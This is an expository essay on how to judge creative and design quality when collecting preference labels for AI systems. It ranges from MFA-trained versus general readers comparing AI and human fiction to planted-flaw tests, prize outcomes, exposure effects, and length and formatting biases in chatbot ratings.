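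First, for each of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Junot Díaz, three of the 28 writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of the required content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This gave 150 pairs of human and AI passages, each pair based on the same content summary. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. These copies supplied the AI passages for another 90 pairs.

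Readers saw two passages, without being told who or what had written them, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The writers judged one another's work but never their own. The table shows the results for writing quality.

| Readers | AI passages | Odds ratio | AI passage chosen | Kappa |
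|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The trained readers chose the prompted AI passage as closer to the author's style 29% of the time, compared with 51% for the general readers. After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 74% and 80%.

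### How to read the odds ratios

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the AI passage in 60% of pairs, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

The odds ratios in this experiment make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds that readers chose an AI passage by the odds that they chose a human one. Because readers had to choose one or the other, the second figure is the reciprocal of the first, and dividing by it squares the odds. If readers chose AI 60% of the time, for example, the ratio is 1.5/0.67, or 2.25. The square root of the ratio gives the ordinary odds. For a ratio of 0.13, those odds are 0.36, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues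 describe the trained readers' preference for human passages as six- to eight-fold, but these readers chose the human passage as better written a little under three times as often as the AI passage.

The average also combines different results for different models. Trained readers chose passages by GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% of the time but chose Claude's 43% of the time, a rate not clearly different from an even split.

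### How a group can lean one way without agreeing

General readers agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance (kappa 0.08), yet they preferred the prompted AI passages 57% of the time, which is far too often to be luck over 2,850 judgements. Both results are possible because kappa measures whether readers agree about which pairs the AI passage won. Suppose every reader has a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair. Two readers will then make the same choice 51% of the time (0.57 × 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.43). Kappa subtracts that 51% as chance agreement, so it is zero.

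A group could show the same pattern if one reader in seven always chose the AI passage and the rest chose at random, so a low kappa can't distinguish a slight preference across the group from a strong preference in a minority. In either case, one general reader's label is very weak evidence about a particular pair, though thousands of labels can show what the group tends to like.

General readers preferred AI more than 50% of the time, so they must have been responding to different features than the trained readers, or giving the same features different weight. If they had applied the same standard less reliably, their preference for AI should have fallen between the trained readers' 27% and the 50% expected from guessing.

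### Whether trained readers notice more flaws

One explanation is that training helps people notice flaws that others miss. The trained readers' agreement and written reasons both fit this explanation. In one comparison, two of them independently objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that trained readers wrote longer explanations than general readers (an average of 126 words versus 79) and quoted particular lines more often. General readers tended to say that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow.

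One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences. The complaint was still reasonable, because readers in the quality task had to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness without seeing the author's original, and long sentences can be hard to follow. Some trained readers may have judged in a similar way. In an interview after the experiment, one worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique" passages.

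### Whether they share the taste of a school

The trained readers may instead have learned what American writing programmes admire. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl, who traced how these programmes taught generations of writers to "show, don't tell" and later to find their own voice. One trained reader, comparing two imitations of Díaz, preferred the human passage because it showed, whereas Gemini's told. That judgement may be sound, but it also follows a rule the programmes teach.

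The experiment's design makes the problem worse, because the judges also wrote the human passages. No one could judge their own work, which prevents simple self-interest, but a group with shared tastes could still be judging passages written to those tastes. All 28 judges lived in the United States and came from a small number of programmes.

Fine-tuning didn't remove this possibility. Díaz, George Saunders and Jhumpa Lahiri, three of the authors whose books the researchers used, have MFAs, so a model trained on their books could learn an MFA style that appeals to MFA graduates. General readers also liked GPT-4o's passages more after fine-tuning (its share rose from 62% to 70%), which suggests that the improvement didn't only reflect MFA taste. But the researchers also used GPT-4o to correct grammar and logical slips in the fine-tuned passages, so copy-editing may explain part of the gain.

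Judges from another tradition, such as editors in Lagos or Delhi with no connection to these programmes, would help separate skill from shared taste, as they would with panels of designers.

### Whether they penalise machine style

A third possibility is that trained readers recognise the habits of AI prose and mark them down. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose passages with higher detection scores, and fine-tuning largely removed this penalty.

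The detection scores add less evidence than they seem to. Pangram scored nearly all the human passages close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages close to 1, so its score is almost equivalent to a label for human or AI authorship. Analyzing quality choices by score therefore measures practically the same thing as comparing AI with human passages. For trained readers, the estimated effect of the score on quality choices is −2.01 on a logarithmic scale, and the logarithm of the odds ratio for AI against human passages is −2.02.

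Claude's results are also evidence against a general penalty for detectable text. Pangram missed only about 3% of the prompted passages overall, so it must have detected at least nine in ten of Claude's, but trained readers still chose Claude's passages 43% of the time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tried to identify what the readers disliked, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association a measured feature accounts for. They calculated each passage's cliché density, the percentage of its words that belonged to clichés. An AI model listed candidate clichés, and two of the researchers kept those they both accepted. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, and the three features in the analysis together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable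 from zero.

So clichés explain a modest part of the trained readers' dislike, and about three quarters of it remains unexplained by anything the researchers measured. Even the part due to clichés is ambiguous, because a cliché is a flaw in human prose, something writing teachers warn against, and a sign of AI authorship. All three explanations therefore predict that trained readers will penalise it. An experimenter could learn more by adding clichés to human passages and removing them from AI ones, then checking whether the readers' choices depended on the clichés or on other signs of AI authorship.

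The reversal after fine-tuning means that either the trained readers were not simply loyal to human authors, or they could not act on that loyalty once the usual signs of AI writing were gone. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them which passages were AI, one said they were "pretty horrified", and several said they no longer trusted their ability to tell the difference.

Two other results suggest that machine style doesn't fully explain why trained readers agreed with each other and differed from the public. Their agreement rose after fine-tuning, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, when it should have fallen if it had come mainly from spotting machine style. The later figure rests on only 30 AI passages, each paired with three human ones. Trained and general readers also still differed after fine-tuning. The gap was not statistically significant in the companion paper, which used 131 general readers,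 but it clearly was with 516.

These percentages describe models from 2024, and there is no reason to expect the same from current ones. AI prose is still recognisable, however. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) describes a test on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If people can pick up on the cues the models use, a trained reader could still learn to spot and penalise an AI style. But a recognisable style needn't be bad, and the same paper shows that models can often name a text's human author too.

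### Poets and students

Researchers compared expert and novice judgements of writing long before language models. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) collected 205 very short science-fiction poems, which students had about ten minutes to write. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated their creativity using Amabile's method of independent judgement.

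The poets' and students' average ratings correlated at only 0.22. The poets agreed with one another more than the students did. For panels of ten, the reliability of the average rating was 0.80 for poets and 0.58 for students. By the formula for panel averages, two poets' ratings typically correlated at about 0.29 and two students' at about 0.12.

The students' average ratings were very reliable, at 0.94, because there were so many students, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlation between the groups. The students had a weak but stable standard of their own, largely unrelated to the poets'. The poets also gave much lower scores, but that comparison is doubtful because the published table lists an average student score of 6.88 for one poem, on a scale that ends at 6.

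Kaufman and colleagues point out that experts can agree and still use inappropriate standards, so they don't conclude that the students were wrong. They say the right judges depend on the purpose. A film studio trying to predict ticket sales may learn more from ordinary filmgoers than from critics. Even among experts, a prizewinning poet may be a worse judge of beginners' poems than a teacher who reads them every week.

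The gap also varies with the groups compared and the trait they judge. In an early study by Amabile, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' and at 0.44 with psychologists'. Another study that Kaufman and colleagues cite found that experts' scores for student art were related to interested non-experts' scores on originality, but not on craftsmanship or overall quality.

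### The AI poetry study and what followed

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-expert readers poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. Across 16,340 judgements, readers judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones. Many people that year took the study as evidence that AI had overtaken famous poets.

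In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Nature Asia reports that those who did not know who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Those told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 qualities, whether or not it was. Believing that a machine wrote something can therefore lower its rating, at least among non-experts. This is one reason to take the machine-style explanation of the MFA readers' choices seriously.

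Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and so easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied within days with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two positions are compatible, because a banal poem can be easy to enjoy on a quick reading, and the ratings came from people who may seldom read poetry.

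General readers also preferred AI prose in a later blind quiz. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers chose the AI passages in the quiz, which *The New York Times* ran in March 2026. These readers were self-selected, but they probably differ from paid online workers, and their preference was similar to the 57% in the experiment. None of these studies of the public shows whether readers would still prefer the AI text after a week with it.

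### Copy-editors marking slop

Marks on a text can show whether two experts object to the same thing, which a preference label can't. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what made a text "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They turned the answers into a list of faults that included repetition, irrelevance and the wrong tone. Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the words that showed any of the faults.

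The editors largely agreed on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. But they didn't agree on whether the whole text was slop. Kappa for the three pairs was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, which is about what chance would produce.

Some of the overlap may be chance, since an editor who highlights half an article will overlap with almost anyone, and the measure doesn't correct for this. Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappa partly to the rarity of slop verdicts, but the editors called 36% of articles slop on average, and a statistic designed to handle uneven categories was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. A likelier reason is that each editor had a different threshold for calling an article slop, as the designers in *TASTE* did when they flagged departures from a brief. Choosing between two texts avoids that problem,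 which may be why the MFA readers agreed much more.

### What a degree, a portfolio or a screening test establishes

An MFA shows that a programme admitted someone and that they have spent years reading, writing and discussing other people's drafts. The 28 writers had also taught undergraduates. This is good evidence of practice and comparison, two of Hume's marks, but weaker evidence of sound judgement and no evidence of freedom from the programme's own prejudices.

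Chakrabarty and colleagues chose MFA writers as judges partly because they think good writers are likely to be good readers. They support using the MFA by noting that 17 of the 20 young novelists on a famous 2010 *New Yorker* list had one. This shows that many successful writers have the degree, but most people with the degree could still be mediocre writers. The list also provides no direct evidence of how well its novelists judge writing.

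A portfolio has the same limitation. It shows what a person can make, perhaps with help from editors and colleagues, and that somebody was willing to publish or pay for it. Kaufman and colleagues mention the view that most people are better at critiquing work than producing it. If so, a developer who insists on a portfolio will turn away some good judges who can't draw or write well. A writer's publications can also reflect the taste of the editors who accepted them, which again raises the question of whose standard the rater has learned.

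Platform screening mostly tests diligence, so it doesn't filter out careful people whose tastes differ. The general readers came from Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and needed a college degree and no record of rejected work. Chakrabarty and colleagues also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. Those who passed still agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on the quality of prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.08.

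Trial tasks can test more than effort, but someone has to decide which answers are good. Shaib and colleagues tried out five copy-editors and kept three, based on their availability and the quality of their annotations. The editors discussed the guide together between rounds, so a good annotator was partly one who had learned to apply the researchers' list. That is a sensible way to hire someone to find repetition or irrelevance. But selecting raters for "taste" by how well they match the staff's favourites is circular, as critics found Hume's account to be. To avoid this, the test needs some items where evidence other than opinion settles which answer is right.

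## Testing verdicts against outside evidence

An outside criterion is evidence about quality that does not come from the ratings under test. The key at the bottom of the cask in Hume's story of two wine tasters is an example, because it was there regardless of what they said. A criterion can be someone's opinion, as long as the raters' verdicts did not influence it.

An outside criterion can show that a model judges better than the people it learned from. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether 861 patients, each with an independent diagnosis, were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and used it on new cases. As Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula is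 consistent while people judge the same case differently on different days. A reward model could outdo its raters in the same way, though it would keep their consistent biases. If Goldberg had compared the formulas only with more of the clinicians' judgements, they would have looked like imperfect copies.

The table lists the main candidates for judging style and design, roughly from most to least independent of the ratings.

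| Outside criterion | What it records | How opinion can get back in |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | What users manage to do | Someone chooses the task |
| Planted flaws | Which version the experimenter damaged | Someone decides that the change is damage |
| Results of carrying out an idea | How the work turned out | Reviewers judge the results |
| Later standing | Sales, new editions, lists of classics | Early verdicts influence later ones |
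| Longer acquaintance | How people respond after more viewing | The later response may be only a liking |

### Known-answer items

Tests with planted flaws are the easiest of these to set up. An experimenter damages good work in one known way, perhaps by scrambling a paragraph or adding clichés, and asks raters which version is better. Researchers also test reward models this way.

If a rater sees 20 such pairs, 15 correct answers is a reasonable pass mark, because someone who guesses on every pair gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A rater who notices the flaw in half the pairs and guesses on the other ten also typically scores 15.

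Pairing a story with a deliberately damaged copy can catch a rater who always prefers the longer story, even though that rater passes every consistency test. If the experimenter damages the copy by adding filler, the copy is longer and the rater gets every pair wrong.

Raters may also notice that a text was edited without noticing that the edit made it worse, for example because an inserted phrase doesn't match the author's vocabulary. To check for this, the experimenter can add pairs in which one version has a harmless edit of the same size. A rater who still nearly always chooses the original in these pairs is probably detecting edits.

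Psychologists tried this method on poetry about a century ago. Two American professors, Abbott and Trabue, assembled sets of four stanzas, each containing an original and three damaged versions. A group of poets, critics and professors had already agreed that the original was best. Rigg, in *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry*, describes a similar test that paired passages by recognised poets with parodies. One passage was the opening of Byron's "She walks in beauty", so some readers could have answered correctly from memory.

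In 1925, The Harvard Crimson's *A Question of Standards* objected that Abbott and Trabue were measuring how well people had learned the taste of their time. Its example was Carl Sandburg's short free-verse poem about fog, compared with a version in ornate, old-fashioned language. Readers in 1925 had learned to admire terse free verse, but a student in 1850 would probably not have chosen Sandburg's poem.

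The same dispute continues over pictures. The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test has 50 pairs of abstract pictures, each with an original and a version meant to be weaker. People score a point for each original they choose, as *The development of visual aesthetic sensitivity in students in China* explains. *Using Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Measures in Museum Studies* defends such tests but accepts that their standard of correctness is a consensus among experts or laypeople. *Individual Differences in Aesthetic Ability* quotes a critic, Gear, who joked that the test measures whether people see harmony in monochrome figures the way the painter Götz, eight other painters and the psychologist Hans Eysenck did.

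The answer key is much more reliable for some kinds of damage than for others. Hardly anyone would prefer a scrambled paragraph to the original. But if raters are judging harmony, and the key is based on which picture some painters found more harmonious, the test measures agreement with those painters.

Even when the answer key is reliable, a perfect score shows only that a rater notices flaws. A proofreader may catch every misplaced heading and still not know which of two clean layouts is more striking. A failing score is more informative, because someone who can't see that a paragraph is out of order is unlikely to judge subtler differences in structure well.

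### Attractive interfaces and usable ones

If a design has a practical purpose, developers can measure how well it works without relying on anyone's taste. They give people a task, such as changing a delivery address, and record how many finish, how long they take and what mistakes they make.

In 1995 Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed 26 screen layouts for a cash machine to 252 people in Japan. Ratings of how easy the layouts looked to use correlated more strongly with ratings of their beauty (0.59) than with features that should make a machine easier to use.

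In an experiment published in 2000, Noam Tractinsky, Adi Katz and Dror Ikar had people use a simulated cash machine rather than only look at its layout. The experiment varied the machine's looks and its actual usability separately. Even after using it, people rated the attractive versions as more usable, while actual usability had no such effect on their ratings.

Good looks don't always make an interface seem easier to use. In 2012 Alexandre Tuch and colleagues had 80 people use one of four versions of an online shop, some of which had serious usability problems. The shop's looks made no difference to how usable people found it, and people found the hard-to-use versions uglier afterwards. Looks probably stop affecting how usable an interface seems once it is frustrating enough to use.

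A label from someone who has only seen a screenshot is therefore weak evidence of usability, even if the question was "which is easier to use?" A better test of a designer is to ask them which of two versions more people will be able to use, then build both and count how many people finish a task with each. If 80% finish with one version and 85% with the other, a developer needs about 900 people on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Task completion also leaves out much of what people want from design, since more people may finish a plain grey form than a beautiful one.

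### Research ideas before and after the work

Reviewers of research proposals, like raters looking at screenshots, judge something that nobody has built. Two linked studies tested the reviewers' verdicts by having researchers carry out the proposed ideas.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared proposals written by 49 researchers in natural language processing with proposals generated by an AI system. Seventy-nine reviewers scored them without knowing which were which and judged the AI ideas more novel, though slightly less feasible.

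In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then assigned 43 of the ideas at random to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers out of ten, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Quality scored | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
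|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the comparison with humans is out of date. The studies are still useful evidence about the reviewers.

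Many reviewers who read only the proposals had assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper would be worth accepting "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Others gave credit for attractive plans that proved impractical. One AI idea won praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the idea used automatic scoring instead. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas in all, though the result held when Si and colleagues excluded those six. Reviewers who saw the experiments also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first group had rarely mentioned.

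Within each group, an idea's score before the work mostly predicted its score afterwards poorly. AI ideas rated more exciting even tended to become papers rated less exciting. Noise explains some of this. If any two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.2, the average of four reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.5, by the formula for panel averages. Two such averages would then correlate at only about 0.5, even if the work had not changed the ideas' merit.

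The outcome here was a second group of reviewers' scores, so it isn't fully independent of opinion. Reviewers in both groups may dislike the same methods because they work in the same field. But the second group could see whether a method had beaten the alternatives, which the first group couldn't have known, however good their taste.

### Prizes and later standing

Researchers can't test verdicts on stories and films by experiment, but they can check old verdicts against later reputation. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, did this for films made between 1950 and 1980, using three lists of the best films of all time from the late 1990s. Of the 31 films that won the Oscar for best picture, 20 were on at least one list, but only about a quarter were on all three. In 18 of the 31 years, the winner was not the film that later opinion ranked highest. In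 1952, the Academy gave the award to *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists, and did not nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three.

The economist Ginsburgh's conclusion that awards are bad predictors of quality seems too harsh on the Oscars. Of the 559 prominent films in the comparison, only 77 (14%) were on any later list, compared with 65% of Oscar winners and 31% of Golden Globe winners. The Academy was quite good at recognising films that would last, but much worse at picking the best film of a strong year.

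Juries for the Booker Prize, which is for novels in English, had the same difficulty with close competitors. For the prizes from 1969 to 1982, Ginsburgh counted the editions of each shortlisted novel that appeared between 11 and 20 years later. Three of the 14 winners had more editions than the other shortlisted novels, two tied and nine had fewer. If each winner was compared with the best of its four competitors, picking winners at random would have done about as well, since it would select the most successful novel one time in five.

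These results don't show that the juries chose badly at the shortlist stage, because Ginsburgh had no comparison group of novels that missed the shortlist. The results also rely on the assumption that later readers and critics had forgotten the prizes. A prize can keep a book in print or a film on television, which gives more people the chance to admire it.

### The piano competition and contamination

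Pianists who finish near the top of the Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium tend to have better careers. This may be because the jury recognised their talent, or because the high placing itself brought them opportunities. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours separated these two explanations using the order in which the pianists played.

The organisers draw the order of performance at random before the competition begins. In the final, twelve pianists play over six evenings, two each night, and everyone performs a concerto written for the occasion, which the jury has never heard before. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, tended to place lower. Ginsburgh and van Ours suggest that the jurors judged more harshly while they were still getting used to the music.

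Because the draw is random, pianists with good slots should be no more talented on average than those with bad slots. If they still have better careers, the likely cause is their better finishing places. Dividing the difference in careers by the difference in places then gives the effect of one place, a method economists call instrumental variables. For example, if a good slot raised a pianist by two places and raised critics' later ratings of them by five points, each place would be worth 2.5 points.

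Ginsburgh's article reports results for 132 finalists between 1952 and 1991. Twelve music critics rated each pianist, for a possible total of 48 points. Finishing one place higher raised this rating by about 2.4 points, give or take 1.3, and made the pianist more likely to appear in catalogues of recordings.

Without the adjustment for playing order, each place was associated with a difference of only 1.5 points. If the jury had ranked the finalists by talent, this figure should have been larger than the adjusted one, because it would include the effect of talent as well as the effect of the place itself. The estimates are too imprecise to show that it was smaller, but they give no sign that places in the final reflected talent. The jury may still have chosen the right twelve finalists from about 85 entrants.

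One weakness is that the calculation also used the pianists' gender, because women tended to get lower places. Gender isn't assigned by a random draw, as playing order is, and it could affect a career directly, for instance if record companies preferred men. The case for a causal effect is stronger when it rests on playing order alone. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) examined the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and also found strong evidence of bias in the rankings.

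An outcome is not independent evidence for a verdict that helped cause it. If a music jury ranked its finalists by lot, the winners would still go on to make more recordings because they had won, and the jury could mistake this for evidence of its good judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease.

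A developer could make the same mistake by putting the posters its raters prefer at the top of a gallery, then citing those posters' higher download numbers as proof that the raters have good taste. The developer can avoid this by showing posters in random positions or by keeping the verdicts sealed until the downloads have been counted.

An audience's verdict can also predict later success better than the experts' verdict. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law studied 370 editions of music competitions that gave both a jury prize and an audience prize. The same person won both almost 40% of the time, but only 27% of the time among pianists. Winning the audience prize predicted winning later competitions, but being the jury's first choice did not. Juries also chose the winners of those later competitions, so a difference between popular and expert taste does not easily explain the result.

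### What longer acquaintance shows

A rater who has twenty seconds to judge a work records a first impression. People who have seen the work many times might give a sounder verdict, if familiarity reveals its faults and merits. But familiarity can also create liking by itself, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) matched 66 pairs of similar Impressionist paintings, each pair by one artist, and counted how often each painting appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. He found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. When 166 students chose the painting they liked best in each pair, they picked the one reproduced more often 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the paintings.

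Publishers may reproduce better pictures more often, so the students could have been responding to quality. Cutting rejects this explanation, writing "I don't believe this for a moment". Children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. That is weak evidence against the quality explanation, because children may also lack the practice to recognize quality.

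In a classroom experiment spanning 21 lectures, Cutting showed students the less reproduced picture from each pair four times and its partner once, for about two seconds each time. The students later chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, while earlier students who had not seen the slides chose it 57% of the time. A few seconds of viewing, spread over weeks, had eliminated the preference for the more reproduced pictures. Cutting admits that quality could still play some part alongside exposure. But if so little viewing can change preferences between good paintings, raters who spend months looking at one generator's images might come to like its style for the same reason.

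All of Cutting's pictures were by admired artists. The philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues therefore compared paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, with paintings by Thomas Kinkade. Critics despised Kinkade, but his paintings of glowing cottages sold widely. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) describes how 57 students saw some of the pictures more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it.

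According to the Tennessee article, liking for Millais did not change significantly, but the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that it rose. The fall in liking for Kinkade is therefore safer to rely on. It conflicts with the idea that exposure always increases liking, and Meskin compares the effect to having a badly made beer, whose faults become obvious after a few drinks.

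However, the experiment used only one painter of each kind, and the researchers chose Kinkade as the bad one partly on their own judgement. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* points out that more of the participants had heard of Millais, whose reputation may have protected his ratings. People can also tire of good things. In one experiment with music, attentive listeners liked the most realistic pieces more over the first few hearings, then less.

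In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) propose repeated viewing as a rough test of whether art is bad. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art in a follow-up study, but dropped him because they came to like his paintings. Their theory supports that choice, but if researchers exclude "bad" paintings that people come to like, their experiment can't detect a growing liking for bad art.

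For preference labels, a repeat viewing is most useful as a check on first impressions. If raters first choose the flashier of two posters, then choose the plainer one after a week with both on the wall, the first label was a poor guide even to their own lasting taste. The later choice may not be the better judgement, though, since exposure may have produced it.

### When to trust a trained eye

Developers can't run tests like these on every label, so they also need some idea in advance of which raters to trust. Kahneman had long documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had long studied people, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to the right answer and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them, which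 usually requires prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected. Experts making long-term political forecasts meet neither condition, and in one large study they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

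The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions in a similar way. Livestock judges, chess masters and grain inspectors showed expertise, but stockbrokers, personnel selectors and court judges performed poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. They also warn that confidence is a bad guide to accuracy, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one.

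Editing is a clear example of fractionated expertise. Ambiguous pronouns, repeated words and missing steps in an argument are regular signs of unclear writing, and an editor soon hears from a confused author or reader. An editor's verdict that a sentence is unclear therefore deserves considerable trust. It is much harder to learn from experience whether a novel should open with its second chapter, because the editor rarely sees how the other opening would have done, and sales also depend on the cover, the reviews and luck. This pattern fits the copy-editors who largely agreed on where a text's faults were but not on whether the text was slop.

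What interface designers learn about usability depends largely on where they have worked. Users behave in regular ways, such as looking for menus in familiar places and missing buttons that don't look like buttons. A designer who regularly watches people use finished work, or sees completion rates for rival versions, can learn these patterns. One who sends off mock-ups and hears only from clients gets feedback just as promptly, but it's about what clients like. The two may have similar portfolios and equally long experience, so a developer hiring raters should ask how they usually found out that their design judgments were wrong.

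Fine art meets the conditions least well. Some cues are regular, such as errors of perspective, which a teacher can point out at once. But artists often win admiration by breaking the patterns that earlier critics learned, and feedback on a critic's verdict may take decades. By then, prizes, prices and repeated exposure may have biased it. A critic can still have excellent judgement about new paintings, but critics have few chances to test their judgement, even over a long career, and developers have even fewer chances to test it.

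## Causes of a label other than quality, and better ways of asking

Even a rater who has been shown to judge quality well produces thousands of labels that nobody checks, and something other than quality may determine any of them. A confound is a feature of an output, or of how a developer presents it, that affects the label but is not the quality being judged.

Suppose raters choose the better written of two opening sentences for a story about a widower. One is "He still asked for two tickets." The other is "Standing at the counter on that grey and rainy afternoon, he found himself asking for two tickets once again, because the habits of a long and happy marriage do not simply disappear." The short sentence is better, because it lets the reader work out what has happened.

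If the shorter of two sentences is better by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, raters who ignore length would choose it 73% of the time. But if raters like the extra length enough to add 1.5 points to the longer sentence, it ends up half a point ahead, and the better sentence wins only 38% of the time. Adding more raters with the same preference wouldn't help, and a reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to score padding highly.

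### Length and formatting

People who compare chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found this on Showdown, a site where users chat with AI models and sometimes compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Almost nine in ten of these users had a college degree, so education doesn't seem to remove the effect.

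Most pairs differ much less in length, and for them length predicts the labels only weakly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of the labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM. Random choice would reproduce 50%, so the Arena figure is what we would see if length decided one label in seven and had no influence on the rest. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The effect evidently varies a lot between datasets, so developers have to measure it on their own labels.

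Longer answers are often more complete, so these figures don't show how much of the effect is a confound. The evidence is clearer in medicine, where researchers can score an answer's safety separately from whether raters prefer it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to medical cases were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

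An experimenter can also separate length from quality by editing the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that pads some answers with filler and cuts others short. A judge who only likes length will choose the padded version over the original, and the full answer over the shortened one. A judge who responds to quality will also choose the full answer, but will reject the padding or see no difference. Human raters could take this test, but the judges here were five AI models, all of which recognised the more complete answers. Claude came closest to the pattern expected of a good judge, choosing the full answer 96% of the time and leaning slightly against the padding.

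Formatting has a similar influence. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text on Showdown, without the headings and bold type that other models used, and they tended to rank lower. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting, the two models' scores rose. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. A model that spends longer on a question may write a better answer.

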